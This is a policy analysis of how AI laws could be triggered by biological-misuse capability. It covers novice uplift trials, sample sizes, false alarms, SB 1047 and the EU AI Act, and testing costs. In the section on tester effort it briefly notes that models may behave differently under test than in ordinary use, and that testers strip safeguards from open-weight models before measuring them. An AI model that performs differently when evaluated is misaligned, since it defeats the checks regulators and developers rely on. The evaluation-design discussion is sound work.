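Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

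The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people did so with the models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

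Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have lowered the success rate a little or more than doubled it.

The results surprised most of the people who tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with the models. A legal threshold based on expert judgement alone would have been wrong in the same way.

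The trial made the work easier for novices in some ways. They did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### Large effects on a screen

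In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect with models of about the same age. The researchers gave 57 novices question sets and computer-based tasks from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those with the internet alone. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, a little more than three times as high.

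On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts working without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores do not show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist.

The models made no clear difference in a long virology exercise, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. All participants had received the paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants didn't have to find the relevant literature, a task models do well.

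The study has weaknesses that would matter more in a legal test. Only ten people answered all the written questions. A few of them found some of the questions posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early. If people can find the questions, developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A regulator would have to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly.

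### How both results can be true

A novice who gets 17% of hard questions right still gets about five in six wrong, and a partly correct answer is of little use in a laboratory procedure. One difficult step can also hide an improvement in an easier one. In Hong and colleagues' internet group, 42 people succeeded at cell culture, and five of them completed the core tasks. In the model group, 53 succeeded at cell culture. If the same share of them had finished, about six would have completed the core tasks. The models could therefore have helped with cell culture and still added only one finisher.

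Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn more like plumbers or surgeons than like other scientists, by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes try 50 times or more before they can move small amounts of liquid properly. Consistent with her account, participants in both trial groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

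Tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had much more trouble with a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice.

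Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but a beginner's poor lab technique improves only with practice. If wrong answers were the main obstacle, a trial of models from mid-2025 may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Novices also did not use the models to their full capability. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not help much.

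### Trials since then

Later trials have mostly tested plans instead of laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with some relevant education but no degree in the subject to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used a model from the start, some used only the internet, and some planned with the internet and then revised with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

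Plans written with the model sometimes received ratings for instruction as high as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A law might therefore cover the model for biology if the trigger were expert-level instruction, but not if it were a measurable improvement over the internet.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a much smaller trial in which ten novices used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero, so the difference came entirely from three people's scores.

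This trial also had no internet-only group. It can suggest that releasing Beam adds little to the help already available from Kimi K3, but it cannot show whether either model is dangerous. The comparison would not qualify under the FRONTIER Act, which rules out other foundation models as a baseline. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

All these studies focus on people with limited training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows, and that experts may use AI to work in a neighbouring discipline. Experts are better able than novices to notice a wrong answer. But METR's author expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. A trigger that relied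 on novice trials could miss a model that helps trained biologists much more than it helps novices.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a hazardous sequence with the internet, and a new model raises this to 10%. That doubles the number of capable people, which a regulator would certainly want to know. Statisticians usually design a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

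n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The trial would need about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, though larger effects are much easier to detect.

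| Rise in success rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| 5% to 20% | About 70 |

A trial with around 76 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference about as large as the one in the last row. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and their sample was large enough to detect that difference. With the rates they actually saw, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

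If the duties apply only when a trial finds statistically significant uplift, a developer can improve its chances of avoiding the duties by recruiting fewer participants. The law could instead require the developer to show that uplift is probably below a stated limit. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial would not have passed, because the upper end of the interval was 2.62. But a small developer might then fail only because it could not recruit enough participants to narrow the interval.

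### False alarms

If hazardous models are rare, most of the models that even an accurate test flags will be harmless. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and five are hazardous. The regulator's test has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the hazardous models, and 95% specificity, so it clears 95% of the harmless ones.

Hazardous models flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

Harmless models flagged: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 49.8

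The test flags about 54 models, four or five of them hazardous. If it flagged the startup's model, the odds would still be about 11 to 1 that the model was harmless. The test would also miss one hazardous model every two years on average.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the law requires of a flagged developer. Fifty false alarms are a nuisance if each developer has to send the regulator a report, but if each has to withhold its model, 50 companies lose a product unnecessarily.

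A second test would help a great deal if it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would then leave six or seven flagged models, about four of them hazardous. But the mistakes would probably overlap. For instance, a model trained on leaked questions might score misleadingly well on any test that used them.

The regulator could also test fewer models. If it could select 50 that included all five hazardous ones, the same test would flag about seven, of which four or five would be hazardous. This is a good statistical reason to filter models before testing them, as Heim and Koessler propose to do with compute. That reasoning fails if the filter removes the hazardous models, as a compute filter might with small biological tools.

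The 90% and 95% figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones. Biosecurity testers have no set of models known to be hazardous on which to check their tests, whereas doctors can check a diagnostic test on patients known to have the disease. Nor can the testers ethically let novices attempt a real attack to see which models helped.

### Biological design tools

For biological design tools, the first task is to create the tests. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model. Published risk evaluations of such models are still rare, even counting developers' own, such as Biohub's.

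The methods for testing chatbots do not transfer easily to a protein design tool, which cannot answer a virology exam. A trial with beginners would mostly measure whether they could install the software. A better trial would compare trained biologists using the tool with others using older ones, but this would require the kind of expert recruitment that METR's author expects to be difficult. Testers can more easily measure the tool's accuracy on harmless stand-in tasks, as Rivera suggested, but they would then have to argue that this accuracy carries over to dangerous tasks.

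Pannu and colleagues also complained that the early studies did not look at combinations of tools, such as a chatbot that operates a design tool. If the law only requires each model to be tested separately, the startup's chatbot and a university's protein model could both pass even if the two together would fail.

### How hard the testers try

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices using the models did much worse than some of those models did alone, so a trial with better-trained users might have found more uplift. METR's author points out that other people may spend months after a release building software that makes the model more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

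Refusals cause a similar problem because tests of safeguards are easy to confuse with tests of ability. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a benchmark of safeguards, measuring whether models refuse hazardous biological requests. In the long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave a model working alone a score of zero when it refused. That is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but with an open-weight model the testers would need to remove the safeguards before measuring what it can do.

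Some models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, so a regulator cannot take a low score entirely at face value.

A statute could partly address this by specifying a minimum testing effort, including how long the testers work, what tools the model gets, and whether they fine-tune it. Every developer would then face the same test. But the specification would reflect the best methods available when it was written, and attackers could use newer ones.

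### Results that nobody can compare

European law already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess biological risk, but it leaves much of the method to them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which Halstead and others published in October 2026, finds the results difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A voluntary policy can still work despite these differences, but under a law, only one of two equally capable models might trigger the duty because one company recruited students for its tests and the other recruited people with doctorates.

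GovAI also complains that developers mostly evaluate the public version of a model and test versions for approved users less consistently. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, but testing Fable with its biology filters on would provide little evidence of what approved organisations can do with Mythos.

GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standard format and state in advance what response each capability threshold will trigger. Standard reporting would be a large change. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier review, which used a set of reporting criteria called STREAM, in which no company's model report met the standard for chemical and biological tests.

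Governments are also commissioning tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations to support the AI Act, after an earlier award from CAISI in the United States. SecureBio also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and its partners on the European contract include GovAI and Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon on its planning trial. The overlap is understandable in a small field, but a regulator would have trouble finding qualified people unconnected with the test to check a disputed result.

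### Acting on imperfect evidence

Supporters of a capability trigger can fairly reply that the law often relies on imperfect tests. In many countries, a driver who fails a roadside breath test has to take a more accurate one before a court will convict. Even then, blood alcohol is a proxy for bad driving, and some people just over the limit would not have crashed. Lawmakers set a limit anyway because they thought it better than acting only after a crash.

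The comparison with drink-driving tests supports using a quick test to decide when to require a better one, but it is less helpful for deciding where to set the limit. Scientists can measure blood alcohol precisely and compare it with decades of accident records. Nobody has similar records linking scores on a virology test to biological attacks, so the choice of score that triggers a legal duty would be largely a matter of judgement.

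Compute thresholds have no established error rate either. No one has shown what share of hazardous models a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch, and it would probably miss nearly all hazardous small design tools. Even a mediocre capability test could be an improvement for those tools. The choice is harder for chatbots, because compute predicts their abilities better and developers can calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold.

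The choice of threshold can also bias the decision against imposing a duty. If the duty applies only when a model can take a novice all the way to a weapon, the regulator needs evidence about every stage, while the developer can defend itself by pointing to any one stage that remains in doubt. At least one stage always will, because nobody can ethically test the whole sequence.

One proposed remedy is to keep the severe thresholds and add warning levels below them. These levels would depend on measurable results, such as how much faster people complete a difficult step or how often an expert has to correct the model. Partial evidence would then trigger lighter duties, such as further testing or a report to the regulator, and the developer would have to explain why nothing more was necessary.

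In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks, so they would not have crossed a threshold based on completion. But the group using models completed cell culture about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference. A warning level based on speed could have required further tests in 2025 without anyone having to claim that the models were dangerous.

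Warning levels would produce more false alarms, however. A regulator who checked 20 unrelated measures of a harmless model at the usual 5% significance level would expect one to look significant by chance. The law would have to name the measures before the trial and limit their number, to stop officials from picking out only the alarming results or developers only the reassuring ones.

METR's author also argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build. He would run large trials perhaps twice a year, each covering several models, and use the results to check the quicker tests companies run before each release. In the meantime, a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months, which he thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later.

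As he recognises, that arrangement depends on being able to reverse a release, so it would not work for the startup's open-weight model. The startup's duties would have to depend on question sets and computer-based tasks, the kinds of test that showed large gains for novices although the laboratory trial did not.

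## Whether developers could tell that the law covers them

Developers can tell whether a capability-based law covers them only if the law states which test result counts. Two legislatures have tried to define this. The first version of California's SB 1047, in 2024, had an equivalent-capability clause, which extends a law to a model below the compute threshold if it performs as well as models above it. The EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models. Both definitions use general performance rather than skill at biology, but a biological definition would raise the same drafting problems.

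### California's equivalent-capability clause

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated from 7 February to 3 September 2024. The main changes to its definition of a "covered model", the kind whose developer had duties, were these:

| Version | Models covered |
|---|---|
| 7 February (introduced) | Above 10^26 operations "in 2024", or likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks |
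| 20 March | Above 10^26 operations, or trained with enough compute to be likely to match a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations and above $100 million in computing costs |
| 3 September (final) | The same until 2027, when a state agency could change the 10^26 figure but not the $100 million |

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) left the choice of benchmarks to industry best practices and standard-setting organisations. It also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability". This prevented developers from escaping the law by doing badly on a single test, but it also meant that an honest startup could not rely on a low score to show that its model was exempt.

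Even the compute threshold in SB 1047 was unclear at first. The words "in 2024" appeared next to the 10^26 figure, so the threshold could be read as applying only to models trained that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the words had been left in by mistake during earlier amendments, and that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to remove them. The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the year only as a point of comparison. It covered a model if its training compute was large enough to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

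In 2024, nobody had yet released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25, and the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 came out in February 2025. A developer in 2024 therefore could not look up such a model's benchmark scores and would have had to extrapolate them from smaller models. The benchmarks could also change, because the clause referred to those "commonly used" to compare leading models, and researchers drop a benchmark once most models do well on it. By 2028, a startup might have found that none of the benchmarks in common use had existed in 2024.

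The developer also had to make this judgement before training, because some duties applied by then, including protecting the model against theft, building a way to shut it down and writing a safety protocol. Compute can roughly predict a model's average performance, but Wiener acknowledged in the committee's analysis that performance on any individual task is less predictable. A startup with an unusual training method would have had little evidence for judging whether the law covered its model.

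A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The committee largely agreed, and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, similarly complained about "multiple unspecified benchmarks". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported a further worry that the clause would cover smaller and smaller models over time.

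*Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a reply to the bill's critics, argued that the definition would not cover any open model then available. That was probably right, but it doesn't address the worry about later years.

The bill's "limited duty exemption" gave developers a better way to tell whether the law covered them. A developer could claim it before training if the planned model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a suitable comparison model and would be no more capable in general. The comparison model could be one that already had the exemption, or one outside the law that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. As leading models improved and passed their safety tests, a startup well behind them would have had many models to compare its own against.

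The exemption would have saved startups money but left them less certain about whether the law covered them. To claim it, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in a model that did not exist yet. The California Legislature also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, so the developer had to predict the effects of other people's changes too.

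Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, replied that perjury means intentionally lying, so nobody commits it by honest mistake. The bill also exempted good-faith errors from penalties if the developer reported them soon after training. These are fair points about punishment, but a two-person startup would still have had to ask a lawyer whether it could sign.

### A price instead of a benchmark

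The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 with the clause still in it. But in his letter dated 20 May, Wiener conceded that some critics had raised good-faith concerns about smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering a new definition. Around the same time he said, "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

On 5 June the California Legislature removed the clause and added the $100 million condition. Developers would calculate the cost from average cloud prices, which the final text specified as those at the start of training. A startup could then tell from its budget whether the law covered it.

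The new test still left some doubt near the $100 million threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi relays a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. The law could therefore cover one developer and not another that did the same amount of training on different rented chips. This is a much smaller problem than an unspecified benchmark, though, since any developer who is unsure is spending close to $100 million and can afford legal advice.

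thezvi objected to what the change would do over time. Under the old clause, better algorithms brought more models into the law. Under the new one, $100 million would buy more computation each year, and better algorithms would make the models below the line more capable. He admitted that the practical effect might be small, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

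The agency could have lowered the compute figure starting in 2027, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stresses that only the legislature could change the dollar figure. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a model that cost $1 million to train by lowering the compute figure, even if the model had turned out to be excellent at hazardous biology.

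The rules on fine-tuning were similarly simplified. The 5 June version of the bill treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. A startup fine-tuning an open-weight model would have needed to know how much compute the original developer had used, so the bill required that developer to supply enough information to work it out. The final version, which the California Legislature passed in late August, instead set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

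Another problem is that an open-weight model may already contain fine-tuning by people who kept no records. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a developer would have duties only if its own fine-tuning passed the threshold by itself. This is probably the clearest drafting in the bill, because a startup would need to check only its own invoices.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill's final definition. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

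Keeping the clause that the June amendment removed would not have met the governor's objection, even though it was the only part of the definition that could cover models below the 10^26 threshold. The clause measured general performance on benchmarks for foundation models. It would never have covered a small protein-design tool like RFdiffusion, which has no score on most of those benchmarks, although in 2028 it would have covered a mediocre chatbot with broad capabilities.

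In the spring, when the clause was still in the bill, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had made much the same point as Newsom. It called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because small models could be riskier than large ones. Narrowing the definition addressed the first complaint but strengthened the second.

Newsom asked for rules based on evidence but did not propose a replacement definition. The House Science Committee Democrats, who also opposed the bill, wrote to the California Assembly's speaker that the benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement it were "significantly underdeveloped". If they were right, a bill based on a model's actual risks would have been even harder for a startup to apply.

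### Europe's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

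Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model qualifies under the first route. A provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Providers can easily tell when a model crosses a compute threshold, and according to a recital in the Act, large training runs take so much planning that they can know in advance.

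If the AI Act is read literally, the same duty to notify applies to a startup whose model matches the most advanced ones but was trained with less than 10^25 operations. The Act does not name the benchmarks for deciding whether a model matches them. Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators later. California's Senate committee had asked who would choose the benchmarks, and in the EU the Commission would. Until it does, a provider below the threshold must make its own comparison.

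In practice, uncertainty about whether the law applies seldom matters for a startup. A company with a world-leading model would know it, and so would everyone else. Most startups can safely assume they don't have one, because the best models keep improving.

### Fixed and moving comparisons

California's clause compared models with the state of the art in 2024, whereas the AI Act compares them with whatever models are most advanced at any given time. The difference was small in 2024 but grows quickly, as the table shows by listing the smallest training run that each of three tests would cover.

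| Year | SB 1047's fixed comparison (dropped in June 2024) | AI Act's moving comparison | SB 1047's $100 million condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

The fixed comparison assumes a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The moving comparison assumes that the largest runs grow fourfold a year from 10^25 in 2024, and that a small developer uses the same methods as the leaders. The cost figures use Heim and Koessler's prices and ignore inflation. These trends could change, and the 2030 figures are little more than an illustration.

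Critics of California's clause were right that it would come to cover smaller developers. By 2028 it would have covered a run costing around $200,000, which a startup or university could easily afford. The limited duty exemption might have spared most of those developers the heavier duties, but they would first have had to work out that they needed it.

Comparing a model with the most advanced models of the day burdens small developers much less, because the threshold rises as the leading models improve. For biological misuse, that is a flaw. If a small model in 2030 gave novices the same help as the best models of 2026, the AI Act's definition would not cover it, because it would be far behind the leading models by then. A law aimed at a particular harm needs a fixed comparison. It also needs a way to exempt the many models that reach the fixed level of general performance but aren't useful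 for causing that harm.

The EU's presumption has become a poorer proxy for the definition it was meant to approximate. On the same assumptions, leading developers use about 16 times the threshold by 2026, so the law presumes that a model just above 10^25 matches the most advanced models when it almost certainly doesn't.

The provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold can contest its classification as a model with systemic risk, but has to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to justify a designation.

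SB 1047 raised the same issue in how it measured harm. The April version treated a capability as hazardous if it made mass casualties much easier to cause than they would be without a covered model. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. Uncovered models seem to count as such sources, so as small models improved, a large developer could have argued that its own model revealed nothing new. The FRONTIER Act rules out most of that argument because it does not count other foundation models as public sources.

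### A startup's model at 10^24 FLOP

Suppose the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model trains a 12-billion-parameter successor on the same 15 trillion tokens and plans to release the weights. The training takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and costs about $750,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

Under the California clause as it stood in April 2024, the startup would not have been covered that year, because nobody could reasonably expect its model to match one trained with over 90 times the compute. Whether the clause covered the same run in 2027 would have been much less clear, because the model might match the 2024 standard on six common benchmarks and miss it on four, and the bill had no rule for combining the results. By late 2028 the startup would probably have had to assume that the law covered it and claim the exemption.

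Under the final version, the startup could have told from the $100 million condition alone that the law did not cover it, because its run cost less than a hundredth of that. If it had instead used the same compute to fine-tune an open-weight model, it would still have been far below both fine-tuning limits.

Under the EU's AI Act, the model counts as general-purpose because it generates text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The startup therefore has the ordinary duties for such models, some of which the Act waives for free and open-source releases. Training used about a ninth of the compute that would create a presumption of systemic risk, and the model's general performance is far below that of the most advanced models, so the startup can reasonably conclude that it has no heavier duties yet.

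It is a little harder for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model to tell whether the law covers it in Europe than under California's final text. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company might have to estimate the original model's training compute, a difficulty California removed from its final text.

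Suppose that, shortly before release, someone tests the startup's model on a set of virology questions and it outscores most experts. The final California text would still have imposed no duties on the startup. The April text would not have imposed any in 2024 either, because virology scores do not measure general performance. Under the AI Act, the startup's position would become uncertain, because the Commission might designate the model.

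Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
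- the number of registered end users

The annex does not say how much each criterion counts. The startup's model would look unremarkable on the first three criteria, and because people download open weights without registering, it might have no countable users. Only its evaluation results would support designation. The word "equivalent" seems open to two readings. A lawyer for the startup would argue that a model so far behind the leaders cannot have "equivalent" capabilities. The Commission could answer that the model's impact on public health might be equivalent even if its general ability is not.

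The example of biological sequences suggests that the drafters had biological models in mind. But designation applies only to general-purpose models, so a tool that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the whole scheme, no matter how hazardous it was.

The Commission does not appear to have published any designation of a model below the threshold, so the startup has no precedent to go by. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any such designation should be public. The heavier duties have applied only since August 2025, so the absence of published designations is weak evidence of how the Commission will use the power.

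### Notice at the price of delay

Supporters of designation can reply that most of this uncertainty is harmless. The startup doesn't have to predict how the Commission will weigh the seven criteria, because the heavier duties would start only when the Commission designated its model. The AI Act also allows fines only for providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, so a developer that reasonably believed its small model was ordinary would have a good defence for the period before the decision.

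Designation is better for startups than California's old clause, under which each developer had to classify its own model and certify the basis for any exemption. Under designation, an authority with technical staff does this work, and it can examine the finished model and take account of discoveries after release. A recital in the AI Act notes that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market and others are using it.

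A designated startup, though, would have to wait six months before it could ask for a reassessment, and it would need new reasons that had arisen since the decision. If the Commission kept the designation, the startup would have to wait another six months to ask again. These waits could decide whether a company with enough money for one year survives. The startup could also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but that is rarely faster.

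Giving developers notice delays protection for the public. Before the Commission can act, someone has to suspect that a small model is dangerous. That might be the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission then has to assess the model and give reasons for its decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for doing so.

Because the startup's model is open-weight, designation after release would come too late to achieve most of its purpose. The company would have to assess and reduce the risks of a model that thousands of people might already have, and protect weights it had already published. DNA suppliers and other developers would still learn of the risk from the decision, and the startup would learn how the Commission might treat its next model.

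The delay would shrink if the Commission reviewed small models before release. But the Commission would need a way to choose which models to review, and evidence about what each could do. If the startup had to supply that evidence, it would learn whether the law covered it only after paying for the tests.

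## What testing would cost startups and academic groups

Arguments about the cost of a capability trigger often fail to separate the cost of finding out whether the law covers a model from the cost of meeting the duties if it does. Under a compute threshold, companies like the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model can find out whether they are covered at almost no cost. Under a capability trigger, every developer whose model might be near the threshold has to pay for at least one test, and most of them will learn that they have no further duties.

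A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "covered developer" each year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the attorney general would have had to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covered them, how complicated this was to determine, and whether outsiders could check it. A capability trigger does badly on the first two criteria but better on the third for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

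The second cost depends on what the duty requires. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year. Spread across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to run the tests.

Safeguards cost much more than testing. METR's author thinks that the filters large companies now use to block help with biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. Four engineers for six months would cost $400,000 at $200,000 a year each, nearly as much as the startup's training run. A filter wouldn't help with an open-weight model, so after a bad test result the startup would probably have to keep the weights private or abandon the model.

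### The price of each test

Test prices run from under a dollar to nearly $2 million.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost 57 cents to run on a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and $81 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GAIA Level 3, a set of harder tasks, cost $15 on the Llama model and $1,265 on GPT-4.5. Neither is a biosecurity test, but a virology question set works in much the same way.

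*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen, even though any given level of performance has become far cheaper. This is because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Researchers spent $5,000 testing GPT-4's handling of long texts, and the paper calls such costs prohibitive for independent and academic testers. The startup would pay less because its model is small, but it would lose some of that saving if the model reasoned at length before answering.

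Writing the test questions also costs money. METR's author estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A startup can use such sets cheaply only because others paid for them, and the expense recurs because models now beat most benchmarks within months.

Published prices for expert red-teaming are hard to find. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes it as slower and more expensive than benchmarks but gives no figure. Staff time is a little easier to document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted lists 20 business days or more as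 the time often needed for an independent evaluation.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR's author says most of that cost is fixed, so companies could pool their money and test several models in one trial. But participants in the trial could use several companies' models, so the result does not show how much any one model helped. Adding a model would be much harder if each one needed its own group of about 76 people.

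### A budget for the startup

Suppose the startup has ten employees who each cost $200,000 a year, or about $4,000 a week. It runs ten question sets five times each on two versions of its model, the original and one fine-tuned to remove refusals and bring out any skill in biology. At $15 a run, a high estimate for such a small model, the 100 runs cost $1,500. Two weeks of an engineer's time cost $8,000, and fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute costs $4,400. The total is about $14,000.

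Red-teaming would cost $136,000 if it took four specialists 20 business days at $1,500 a day each, plus an engineer to help them. The day rate and the number of specialists are guesses. A four-day exercise like SecureBio's would cost about a fifth as much.

| Test | Cost | Share of the startup's $440,000 training run | Share of a $70 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | $14,000 | 3% | 0.02% |
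| Expert red-teaming | $136,000 | 31% | 0.2% |
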